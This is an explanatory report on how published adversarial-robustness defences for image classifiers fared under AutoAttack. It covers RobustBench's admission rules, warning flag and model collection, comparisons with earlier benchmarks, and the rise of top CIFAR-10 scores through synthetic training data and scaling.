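Trained networks were already online for 42 of the 49 models. Developers sent four more on request, and Croce and Hein retrained the remaining three with the developers' own code. This reduced the risk of the kind of re-implementation error that had spoiled one of the 2018 tests. The study leaves out several other defences because their developers didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code. Researchers who share their models are probably more careful than average, so the results may make published defences look somewhat more robust than they are.

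### Small overestimates and collapses

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models. The exception was a network from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019). The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those.

The other 35 models had a median drop of about 3 points. The network by Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points, and so did one by Carmon and colleagues, who had added unlabelled pictures to adversarial training. Errors of this size do little harm if they affect all models about equally. Carmon's network led Mądry's by 15.5 points before the re-test and by 15.5 points after it. (Some published figures came from only part of the test set, so a little of the difference may be due to sampling.)

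The 13 large drops came from ten papers. Leading conferences had accepted eight of the papers, and ICLR had rejected the other two. The table lists three models that held up, then six with large drops. All the models classify CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, except the last, which classifies MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3.

| Network | Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Full AutoAttack |
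|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.84% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.26% |
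| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% |

The cross-entropy column shows that Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss was enough to push accuracy on the last three networks far below the published figures, so the developers' own attacks must have been weak. Croce and Hein also ran plain PGD on these networks for 100 iterations with five restarts. It left less accuracy than the developers had reported at all three step sizes Croce and Hein tested, with and without momentum. The same is true of two ensembles by Pang and colleagues (2019), whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced from 34.0% to 1.02% and from 30.4% to zero, and of the network by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps. For six of the 13 collapses, the developers could have found a large part of the problem with an attack that had been standard since 2017.

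Cross-entropy would have misled a careful evaluator on the other seven defences too. With that loss, Auto-PGD measured robust accuracy within four points of the published figure on six of them. On the seventh, the 2020 network by Pang and colleagues, whose gradients vanish, it measured far more than the published figure. Pang and colleagues also reported 55.0% for a version of their defence that used adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced that to 43.48%, so almost all of the remaining robustness seems to have come from the adversarial training.

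### Imbalanced gradients

Five of those seven networks come from four related defences, by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, Kim and Wang, and Wang and Zhang. All four use some form of adversarial training, and they keep 27% to 37% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their gradients don't vanish, but attacks that follow those gradients still fail. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Imbalanced Gradients*.

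The explanation starts from the margin, which Carlini and Wagner used as a loss. It is the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit. An attack can increase this loss by raising the wrong logit or lowering the correct one, and the gradient adds the two effects together. Suppose a small increase in one colour value lowers the correct logit by 3 units and the wrong logit by 1. The loss rises by 2, so the attack increases the colour value. But if the correct logit soon levels off, the attack reaches the upper limit of the allowed range without changing the answer. Decreasing the value might have raised the wrong logit enough to change the answer, but the attack didn't try this because the larger effect on the correct logit determined the gradient's sign.

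Ma and colleagues measure the problem with a gradient imbalance ratio. They consider only the pixel values where the two effects pull in opposite directions, and divide these into values where the wrong logit's effect is larger and values where the correct logit's effect is larger. Adding up the sizes of the combined gradient in each group gives r₁ and r₂, and

imbalance ratio = max( r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁ )

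A ratio of 1 means neither effect dominates overall. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the four defences were more imbalanced than a network with standard adversarial training.

They then ran 20-step PGD using only the wrong logit. This weakened the attack on the standard adversarially trained network, as one would expect from discarding half the information, but strengthened it on all four imbalanced defences. This is good evidence that the correct-logit half of the loss had been pushing the attack in the wrong direction on those defences. Cross-entropy did about as well on them as an attack on the correct logit alone, which fits the high accuracy they kept against it in the re-test.

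Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as one of the main causes of the gradient imbalance. Ordinary training pushes a network towards 100% confidence in the correct class, while label smoothing sets a lower target and shares the rest among the other classes. Zhang and Wang's method uses label smoothing, and two other methods, one by Zhang and Xu and one by Wang and Zhang, also alter the labels during training. According to Ma and colleagues, the usual checks for masked gradients don't detect the imbalance.

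AutoAttack avoids much of this problem by changing the loss and targeting particular classes. Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's network to 71.40% with cross-entropy, 49.40% with untargeted DLR and 37.54% with targeted DLR. But the DLR loss also contains both logits, so imbalance can still affect it. Ma and colleagues designed an attack that follows one logit at a time before switching to the full margin. On 6 of 17 defences, it lowered accuracy by at least 2 points more than the best existing single attack, and an ensemble built on it beat AutoAttack on most of the 17. AutoAttack's accuracy figures for these defences are therefore probably still somewhat too high.

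### Randomized models

Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six randomized networks, testing three of them at two budgets. Accuracy fell in every test, and by more than 10 points in seven. The accuracy of ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, fell from 52.8% to 26.3% with adversarial training and from 40.8% to 18.2% without it.

The most telling results concern three versions of a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues. The versions differ in how many random refinement steps they apply to a picture before classifying it:

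| Refinement steps | Published robust accuracy at 8/255 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Ten random steps add nearly 28 points of robustness in the published figures but less than 4 under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein computed adversarial examples on the version without refinement and reused them on the other two, so attacking those two directly might have shrunk the benefit further. The published column is approximate because the original paper had only plots, and Croce and Hein extrapolated from tables in a later version.

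### The one figure that held

Qin and colleagues at DeepMind reported 52.81% robust accuracy for their best CIFAR-10 network, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%, a difference of three pictures in 10,000. Their defence trains the network with a penalty for sharp curvature in its loss near each training picture. If the loss is nearly a straight slope, a few gradient steps can find its highest point, so an attack is less likely to miss adversarial examples.

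The published figure held up mainly because the team had attacked its own network thoroughly. Their strongest attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with 20 restarts per class and 200 steps per restart. A picture that survives every restart takes 36,000 iterations, or about 72,000 passes through the network, compared with about 9,700 for AutoAttack. Much of the benefit came from the targeting. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) reports that a single restart of this kind of attack was more effective than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

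Qin and colleagues also ran weaker attacks on the same networks. Their results include TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy:

| Training method | Weak attack | Strong untargeted attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Local linearization | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |

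Standard adversarial training looks best under the weak attack, with TRADES worst by a wide margin, but it comes last under the strongest attack. Even a few points of overestimation can therefore reverse a ranking if the methods are close together and the attack overestimates their robustness by different amounts.

The same team had already re-tested the original TRADES network, which had a published robust accuracy of 56.43%. They measured 52.58%, half a percentage point below what AutoAttack later found with a very slightly smaller perturbation limit. So a patient evaluator could match or beat AutoAttack's results in 2019. AutoAttack made comparable results available to people with less computing power and less experience of attacking networks.

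### How close the results are to the truth

One of the MNIST networks in the re-test came with a proof of robustness, which limits how far AutoAttack's figure for that network can be above the truth. The network used the method from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

The method builds on interval bound propagation. Instead of a single picture, the computer passes a range for every pixel value through the network, and works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the rule is

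new centre = W · centre + b

new radius = |W| · radius

If a neuron computes 2u − v, and u and v each lie between 0.2 and 0.8, its output range has a centre of 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a radius of 2 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the output must lie between −0.4 and 1.4. At the last layer, the computer checks the correct class's lead over each rival. If the lowest possible lead is positive for every rival, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

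The ranges are often wider than necessary, because the rule treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs. If two neurons both output u and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the rule gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Early in training, Zhang and colleagues therefore combine these ranges with tighter bounds that take longer to compute. They train the network to do well in the worst case that the bounds allow, and it gradually learns weights that keep the simple ranges narrow.

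The network in the re-test has a certified accuracy under attack of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no attack could succeed on more than 64 further pictures out of 10,000. Almost all of AutoAttack's result came from Square Attack, which reduced accuracy to 93.97% by itself, while targeted DLR reduced it to 94.88% and FAB to 96.84%.

*Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) reports a verified error of 8.05% for a second MNIST network, which means a certified accuracy of 91.95%. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 92.83% on the paper's network, again less than a percentage point above the certified bound.

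These comparisons are encouraging, but they cover only networks trained to be easy to certify. That training lowers accuracy on harder pictures. Zhang and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 33.06%, with a network that classified only 45.98% of unaltered pictures correctly. The leading CIFAR-10 networks in the re-test had no comparable proof, and later attacks lowered AutoAttack's figures. The 2022 attack described in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* left lower robust accuracy than existing methods on each of nearly 50 defence models, with about a tenth of the iterations.

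### What happened to the ranking

The re-test changed which ideas seemed to work. It included 25 CIFAR-10 networks at the usual budget of 8/255. By published figures, the top five were those of Zhang and Xu (17th under AutoAttack), Wang and Zhang (22nd), Carmon and colleagues (moved up to 1st), Zhang and Wang (16th), and a second network by Wang and Zhang (21st).

The new leaders were mostly variations on adversarial training:

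| Network | What it adds | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | Unlabelled pictures | 59.53% |
| Alayrac and colleagues | Unlabelled pictures | 56.03% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Pre-training on other data | 54.92% |
| Rice and colleagues | Stopping training early | 53.42% |
| Qin and colleagues | A penalty on curvature, in place of training on PGD examples | 52.84% |
| Mądry and colleagues (baseline) | Nothing | 44.04% |

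Robustness had therefore improved by up to 15 points since the 2018 baseline, but much of the improvement came from extra data and better training schedules. Seven of the 25 networks had published figures above Mądry's but turned out to be less robust than his. Four of the seven had published leads of more than 11 points, while the lead for Ding and colleagues' network was only a seventh of a point.

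The ranking did not follow network size. Alayrac's network has 106 layers and came second to one with 28. Wong and colleagues proposed a much faster form of adversarial training, and their 18-layer network scored 43.21%, less than one percentage point below the far larger baseline.

High clean accuracy would have been a useful warning sign. Researchers had often observed that networks lose accuracy on unaltered pictures as they become more robust, and several of the collapsed defences seemed to have escaped this trade-off. Among the 25 networks, the seven with the highest clean accuracy all lost more than 15 points of robust accuracy in the re-test. Some of them may still be reasonable compromises between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and Wang's network classified 89.98% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 87.14% for the baseline, but its robust accuracy was 7 points lower than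 the baseline's. Zhang and Wang had reported that it was more than 13 points higher.

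## How RobustBench admits, tests and ranks models

Croce and Hein put the results of their 2020 re-test online as a leaderboard. RobustBench grew out of that page and replaced it, adding more datasets, rules for new entries and a collection of trained networks to download. According to its home page, the project was needed because researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on robustness and it was still unclear which approaches worked and which only seemed to.

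### From submission to ranking

Developers submit a network through a form on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. The project's software runs AutoAttack on the network and writes the results to a short file. Developers add other details by hand, including the architecture, any extra training data and the robust accuracy they reported in their paper. Croce and colleagues show the file for a network by Rice and colleagues, who stopped adversarial training early. It lists 85.34% clean accuracy, 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack and the 58% robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues had reported, an overestimate of more than four points.

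A new entry needs a public paper or preprint that describes the method. The developers must also share the trained weights with the maintainers, who rerun AutoAttack. Developers who don't want to publish their weights can email them to the maintainers, in which case the model appears on the leaderboard but not in the public collection.

The maintainers also accept temporary entries from teams that have run AutoAttack themselves but haven't shared their weights. They mark these results "unverified" and may remove them if the teams never share the weights. Without the weights, nobody else can confirm the result or try a different attack on the model.

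For each network, the leaderboard gives the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack so far. Anyone can report a lower figure through a GitHub form. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 network, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had 66.58% under AutoAttack, but its lowest known robust accuracy was 66.56% because its developers had also run a version of PGD that targets several wrong classes in turn. The rankings in the project's documentation use the lower figure.

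AutoAttack's random choices hardly affect the result. Croce and colleagues ran the test four times on each of four networks, and the standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points. Each run took 1.6 to 15.1 hours on one data-centre GPU. The choice of test pictures matters more. For a network with 60% robust accuracy, a different random sample of 10,000 pictures would typically change that figure by about half a percentage point. Many neighbouring entries differ by less than that, although testing them all on the same pictures removes some of the noise from the comparison.

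A higher rank also doesn't prove that a training method is better. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the entries differ so much in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic data that the training method's contribution is hard to isolate. The leaderboard has a column for extra data, but in 2021 it showed none for the third-placed network, although its developers had trained it on additional synthetic images. Only a note under the paper's title mentioned them.

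### Datasets and budgets

RobustBench has separate rankings for different datasets and threat models. These were the rankings in the 2021 paper:

| Pictures | Threat model | Budget | Networks ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Common corruptions | none | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Common corruptions | none | 4 |
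| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 6 |
| ImageNet | Common corruptions | none | 7 |

(The paper also sets an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-100, but nobody had yet entered a network.)

Common corruptions are image changes, such as fog, that could occur without an attacker. The test applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity and averages the network's accuracy over all of them. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores instead estimate worst-case accuracy.

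ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 pictures, too many for AutoAttack, so the maintainers drew a random sample of 5,000 and use it for every network. Networks shrink and crop the pictures to different sizes, which the maintainers treat as part of each network's design. They apply the same ℓ∞ budget to every network, which is reasonable because that budget limits each colour value separately. An ℓ2 budget would be harder to share, because the same small change to every value adds up to a larger ℓ2 distance in a larger picture.

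The way images are prepared can affect the rankings. In May 2022 the maintainers found that their software had been needlessly resizing and cropping the corrupted ImageNet images, and fixing this swapped the top two networks.

RobustBench's lists include one ordinary network for CIFAR-10, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and one for ImageNet. They don't include an ordinary counterpart for each architecture, so readers can't easily see how much clean accuracy a particular network lost through robust training. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticizes RobustBench for providing no results for ordinary networks, which is slightly too strong given these two entries.

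### The three restrictions

RobustBench excludes three types of classifier because standard attacks often fail on them whether or not they are robust.

A classifier must have useful gradients, meaning its output generally changes when the picture changes slightly. This rules out thermometer encoding and other defences that round their input to a few levels. Black-box attacks still work on such defences, but they are usually weaker than attacks that use gradients. A smooth approximation like the one Athalye and colleagues used can restore the gradient, but evaluators must design one for each defence, so it can't be part of a standard test.

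A classifier must also return the same output every time it is given the same image. Averaging gradients over many runs isn't always enough to deal with randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that its authors ran AutoAttack on a simple randomized ensemble without realizing that the standard version can fail on such models. AutoAttack detected the randomness but printed only what they call an "easy-to-miss warning".

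Finally, RobustBench does not admit classifiers that run an optimization loop while classifying a picture. Defense-GAN, for example, searches step by step for an input that makes an image generator reproduce the picture, then classifies the generator's version. To compute an exact gradient, an attacker would have to work backwards through every step of that search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Evaluators usually attack these defences with hand-designed loss functions.

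These rules would have excluded at least five of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested in 2018. Accuracy fell to zero for four of the five, so the rules would have kept out little of value in that group. But they also exclude some sound ideas. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and can even make it possible to prove a lower bound. (They do accept networks with such proofs if the networks meet the restrictions.)

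The RobustBench paper also admits that the rules could bias the leaderboard and discourage research on the excluded designs. It puts reliable results ahead of accepting every defence, and promises to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for these models. The leading network is therefore the best of those that AutoAttack can test fairly well, and a better defence may exist among the excluded designs.

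### The warning flag

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets all three restrictions. According to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, one warning sign is a black-box attack that works better than white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues built an automatic check for this into AutoAttack, which runs the black-box Square Attack last and prints a warning if it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three white-box attacks. On a test of 10,000 pictures, the warning means that Square Attack fooled the network on more than 20 pictures that had survived the other attacks.

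The maintainers mark the entry as potentially unreliable, try further attacks themselves and invite others to do the same. They introduced the check because of Xiao and colleagues' network, whose output jumps, and that network was still the only flagged entry in the 2021 paper. A copy of the AutoAttack documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the automatic checks to September 2021. Other checks warn users when a classifier seems to break one of the restrictions.

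The flag detects only failures that Square Attack exposes. AutoAttack probably still overstates the robustness of defences with imbalanced gradients, but the flag would probably not appear for Kim and Wang's network, because Square Attack was much weaker than FAB on it. The flag can also appear when the result is almost right. It would probably have appeared for the MNIST network with certified robustness, where Square Attack clearly beat the white-box attacks but the final figure was very close to the proved lower bound.

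### The Model Zoo

The Model Zoo is RobustBench's collection of trained networks, which had grown to more than 80 by late 2021. Before, researchers who used another team's network often had to work out small differences in its architecture or in how it rescaled the colour values. Croce and colleagues got the developers' permission and put the networks into a common format, so a user can download and load any of them with two lines of code.

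The collection gives people who design attacks more networks to try them on. Most of these people had been testing new ℓ∞ attacks on only two well-known defences, the network by Mądry and colleagues and TRADES. By 2021 the three best attacks on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network were within 0.07 percentage points of one another. A tiny improvement there might only show that an attack suits that network.

Croce and colleagues also used the collection to study what else changes when a network becomes more robust. One question was whether the networks' confidence matches their accuracy. They sorted each network's answers into 15 groups by confidence and calculated

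calibration error = sum over groups of ( share of answers in the group × | accuracy − average confidence | )

If a network is 50% confident on average in one group of answers but gets 85% of them right, that group has a gap of 35 points. The ordinary network's overall calibration error was about 4%. The ℓ∞-robust networks averaged 21%, and one reached 70%. Nearly all the robust networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied.

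Dividing the logits by a positive constant changes a network's confidence without changing its answers. For most of the robust networks, the best constant was below 1, which raises confidence. This correction removed much, but not all, of the difference in calibration between robust and ordinary networks. Not every kind of robust training produces that difference, since one ℓ2-robust network had a calibration error of only 1.41% before any correction.

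The collection also helped to qualify earlier privacy research, which had suggested that robust training makes it easier to tell whether a particular picture was in the training data. Croce and colleagues tried to infer this from each network's confidence on adversarial pictures. The results varied widely, and some robust networks leaked less information than the ordinary one. Leakage rose mainly with the gap between a network's accuracy on its training pictures and on new ones, a pattern that a study of only one or two networks could easily have missed.

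### How earlier benchmarks differed

Before RobustBench, several projects had tried to compare defences. Contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 ranked their entries, but their fixed deadlines excluded later work.

RobustML is a website that lists developers' robustness claims and outsiders' attempts to refute them. This approach suits adaptive attacks, but no standard attack is run on every defence, so a defence that nobody attacks keeps the figure its developers claimed. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders submitted results too rarely for the site to give a full picture of recent work.

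DEEPSEC, a testing platform that Ling and colleagues introduced in 2019, applied a common set of attacks to many defences. But as Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, its developers computed the adversarial examples on undefended networks and then reused them on the defended ones. They also averaged the results over different attacks, so a defence that resists nine attacks completely and always fails against a tenth would score 90%, although an attacker could break it every time.

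Carlini found serious implementation errors too. On the same MNIST network, DEEPSEC's version of FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time, while his own succeeded 66% of the time. DEEPSEC's developers had run adversarial training for 20 passes through the training data instead of the recommended 83, and wrongly concluded that a weaker form of the method worked better. Some of their tests allowed each pixel to change by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey.

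The RayS leaderboard used a single strong attack that needs only the predicted class. The attack, introduced in *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020), considers only directions in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. It reverses the direction for a large block of the picture, then for smaller and smaller blocks. After each reversal, one query checks whether the network still gets the picture wrong at the shortest distance found so far. If it does, the attack searches for a shorter distance in the new direction. Otherwise, it returns to the previous direction.

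RayS exposed some weak defences that PGD had missed, but it was less accurate than AutoAttack:

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.3% | 57.3% | 53.08% |
| Kim and Wang | 60.1% | 42.5% | 34.22% |
| Zhang and Xu | 75.3% | 46.9% | 36.45% |

The PGD and RayS figures come from 1,000 pictures, so small differences from AutoAttack's results may be due to chance. RayS correctly ranked TRADES above the two weaker defences. But it gave TRADES a higher robust accuracy than the 56.43% that the defence's developers had reported, and its figures for the other two networks were eight to ten points higher than AutoAttack's.

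*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reported a much broader comparison, with 15 attacks on 16 models, two of them undefended. It plotted accuracy against both the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps or queries. The curves showed that one defence can be more accurate than another at a small budget and less accurate at a larger one. The older benchmark is more informative in this respect, because RobustBench's fixed budgets don't show such reversals.

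But Dong and colleagues accepted randomized defences and others that are hard to test with standard attacks. Croce and colleagues also object that the comparison omitted some of the best defences and attacks and sometimes reported higher robust accuracy than the original papers. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a later benchmark from the same line of work, kept the curves and added AutoAttack.

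In 2020, it was unclear which of these projects would last. That October, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* listed the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the AutoAttack leaderboard and the RayS leaderboard together. RobustBench combined AutoAttack's standard test with RobustML's openness to outside attacks. Its maintainers also promised to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation.

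### Who built it and who paid

Eight researchers built RobustBench: Croce and Hein at Tübingen, Andriushchenko, Debenedetti and Flammarion at EPFL, Sehwag and Mittal at Princeton, and Chiang, listed at Purdue University in the conference version of the paper. Croce and Hein had also designed AutoAttack, the main test, and several of the eight have networks on the leaderboard. The public code and weights reduce this conflict of interest because outsiders can repeat most of the evaluations.

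Germany's federal research ministry and the German Research Foundation supported the Tübingen researchers. The Princeton researchers received money from the US National Science Foundation, US Army and Navy research programmes, the Schmidt DataX Fund and the Princeton E-ffiliates Partnership. The benchmark cost little to maintain. The networks took up 24 gigabytes on an online storage plan that cost two dollars a month, and the evaluations ran on computers the research groups already had.

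RobustBench gave adaptive attacks a larger role as it developed. In a workshop paper from spring 2021, Croce and colleagues expected these attacks to supplement AutoAttack in "some exceptional cases". In the NeurIPS version later that year, they encouraged adaptive attacks on any ranked network and added the warning flag to show where they were most needed. They thanked the reviewers for helping to make the discussion of standard and adaptive attacks more balanced.

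## How the protocol became the default and what the rankings record

AutoAttack soon spread beyond the groups that built it. It was released in 2020, and in October of that year Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind in London used AutoAttack accuracy to plot the field's progress on CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Some of them had developed a rival attack at DeepMind.

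In recent papers, researchers on other continents treat AutoAttack as the normal test. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), writing from South Africa, say in *Does simple trump complex?* that it "has become the standard benchmark". Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, call it "the community-standard ensemble attack" in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*.

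A few remarks like these can't show what share of researchers use AutoAttack, but both of these groups used it as a routine measuring tool. Yu and colleagues tried 150 variants of the activation function, the function each neuron applies to its summed input, and measured robustness with AutoAttack throughout. Brooks and colleagues used it to find out which parts of two training methods make them effective.

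### Why adoption was cheap

AutoAttack is free, requires no tuning, and runs in two lines of code. Installing RobustBench also installs AutoAttack, so anyone who downloads a pretrained model from RobustBench for comparison already has the test.

The instructions by Croce and colleagues include a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. Without an attack, the network by Carmon and colleagues classifies 46 of them correctly. That number falls to 29 under plain PGD from another software library, and to 26 under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, which take 17 seconds. By August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, 735 GitHub users had bookmarked the RobustBench code and 100 had made their own copies.

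### The rise in the top score

The table tracks the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using figures from RobustBench. It omits networks whose robust accuracy fell below the leader's under later attacks.

| Date of paper | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy | Layers | Pictures added in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (leader in early 2020) | 59.53% | 89.69% | 28 | Real |
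| October 2020 | 65.88% | 91.10% | 70 | Real |
| March 2021 | 66.58% | 92.23% | 70 | Real |
| February 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 70 | 50 million synthetic |
| Late 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 70 | 50 million synthetic |
| April 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 94 | 300 million synthetic |

Gowal and colleagues produced the jump in October 2020. They trained more than 150 networks to see which choices mattered, and credited a combination of small factors, the largest of which was extra data. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary classifier had labelled automatically, raised the robust accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network from 50.80% to 58.41%. With extra data and their improved training, a network with 36 million weights reached 62.80%, and a larger one with 267 million reached 65.88%.

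Another gain came from averaging the weights θ over the course of training:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The average θ′ changes slowly because τ is close to 1, and the finished classifier uses θ′ instead of the last θ. For networks trained without extra data, using the average helped about as much as switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES.

One large network in the same study, trained with a method called MART, kept 71.08% accuracy against 20-step PGD. That would have beaten the team's record by five points, but the team's stronger attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 60.63%.

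### Synthetic pictures

Extra pictures help partly because adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. Partway through training, robust accuracy starts to fall on new pictures while it keeps rising on the training pictures. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a remedy that needed no outside pictures. Their baseline was the earlier DeepMind network trained without extra data, which had a robust accuracy of about 57%.

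CutMix, which replaces part of one training picture with part of another, raised robust accuracy to 60.07% when combined with weight averaging. Pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, raised it to 63.58%, and the two together reached 64.20%. The size of the gain from generated pictures is surprising, because the generator had learned only from CIFAR-10's own training pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that generated pictures are more varied than cut-and-pasted ones, which stay too close to the originals.

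Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) switched to a newer generator with more realistic output and reached 70.69%. Even its 28-layer network, trained with 20 million synthetic pictures, scored 67.31%, beating the much larger 2021 leader. Peng and colleagues then gained another 0.38 points by changing the network's architecture.

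The top ten networks on the leaderboard now all use synthetic pictures, from 20 million to 300 million, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. The best listed network with no added pictures, real or synthetic, scores 58.09%, less than a point above Gowal and colleagues' 2020 result without extra data. The CutMix network with 60.07% isn't on the list. The rise in the top score since 2020 has therefore come mainly from more and better training pictures and the computing power to use them.

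### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further this could go. The team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic pictures, one of them simplifies to

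L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects E. Lower-quality pictures raise both B and E.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between the size of the network and the number of training pictures. With ten times as much computation, both should be about three times as large. By this standard, the 2023 leader by Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more pictures, and it scored 71.59%. With more computation, they reached 73.71%.

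They don't expect scaling to raise the score much further. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. Even with unlimited computation, the score given by the formula levels off near 90%.

To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the misclassified pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or made it look like a different one. Without them, the network would score 79.49%.

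The match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. The formula extrapolates far beyond the largest training run and comes from a single family of networks, and the human figure is based on three colleagues and an untested assumption about the easier pictures. The invalid pictures are firmer evidence. They suggest that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a picture shows, in which case 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

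### Who holds first place

Sources differ on which network currently leads because they sort the leaderboard by different columns. *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse as the most robust, with 75.28%, while other papers list the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench ranks by the lowest known accuracy, and a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 has their network first with 73.71% and MeanSparse second with 73.10%.

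*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a step before each activation function in an already trained network, in this case the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. The step replaces any value close to its average with the average itself. If the average is 1.0 and values within 0.1 of it count as close, 1.07 becomes 1.0, while 1.2 stays unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them.

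The gradient is zero inside the band, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. They argue that the robustness is still real because the network also did better against black-box attacks and an adaptive attack lowered its accuracy only slightly. The leaderboard's figure contradicts this, since it is lower than the score of the original network without MeanSparse. That figure comes from Auto-PGD combined with the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018.

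The same thing happened to two other additions to leading networks:

| Addition | Original network, AutoAttack | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on Peng and colleagues' network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE on Rebuffi and colleagues' network | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

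Kang and colleagues' neural ODE is a block designed to pull slightly different inputs towards the same internal state. An evaluator could defeat it just by computing adversarial examples on Rebuffi and colleagues' network and reusing them. In all three cases, the addition raised the AutoAttack score, but a better-chosen attack then reduced accuracy to below that of the original network. This suggests that the additions mostly made the networks harder to attack with AutoAttack.

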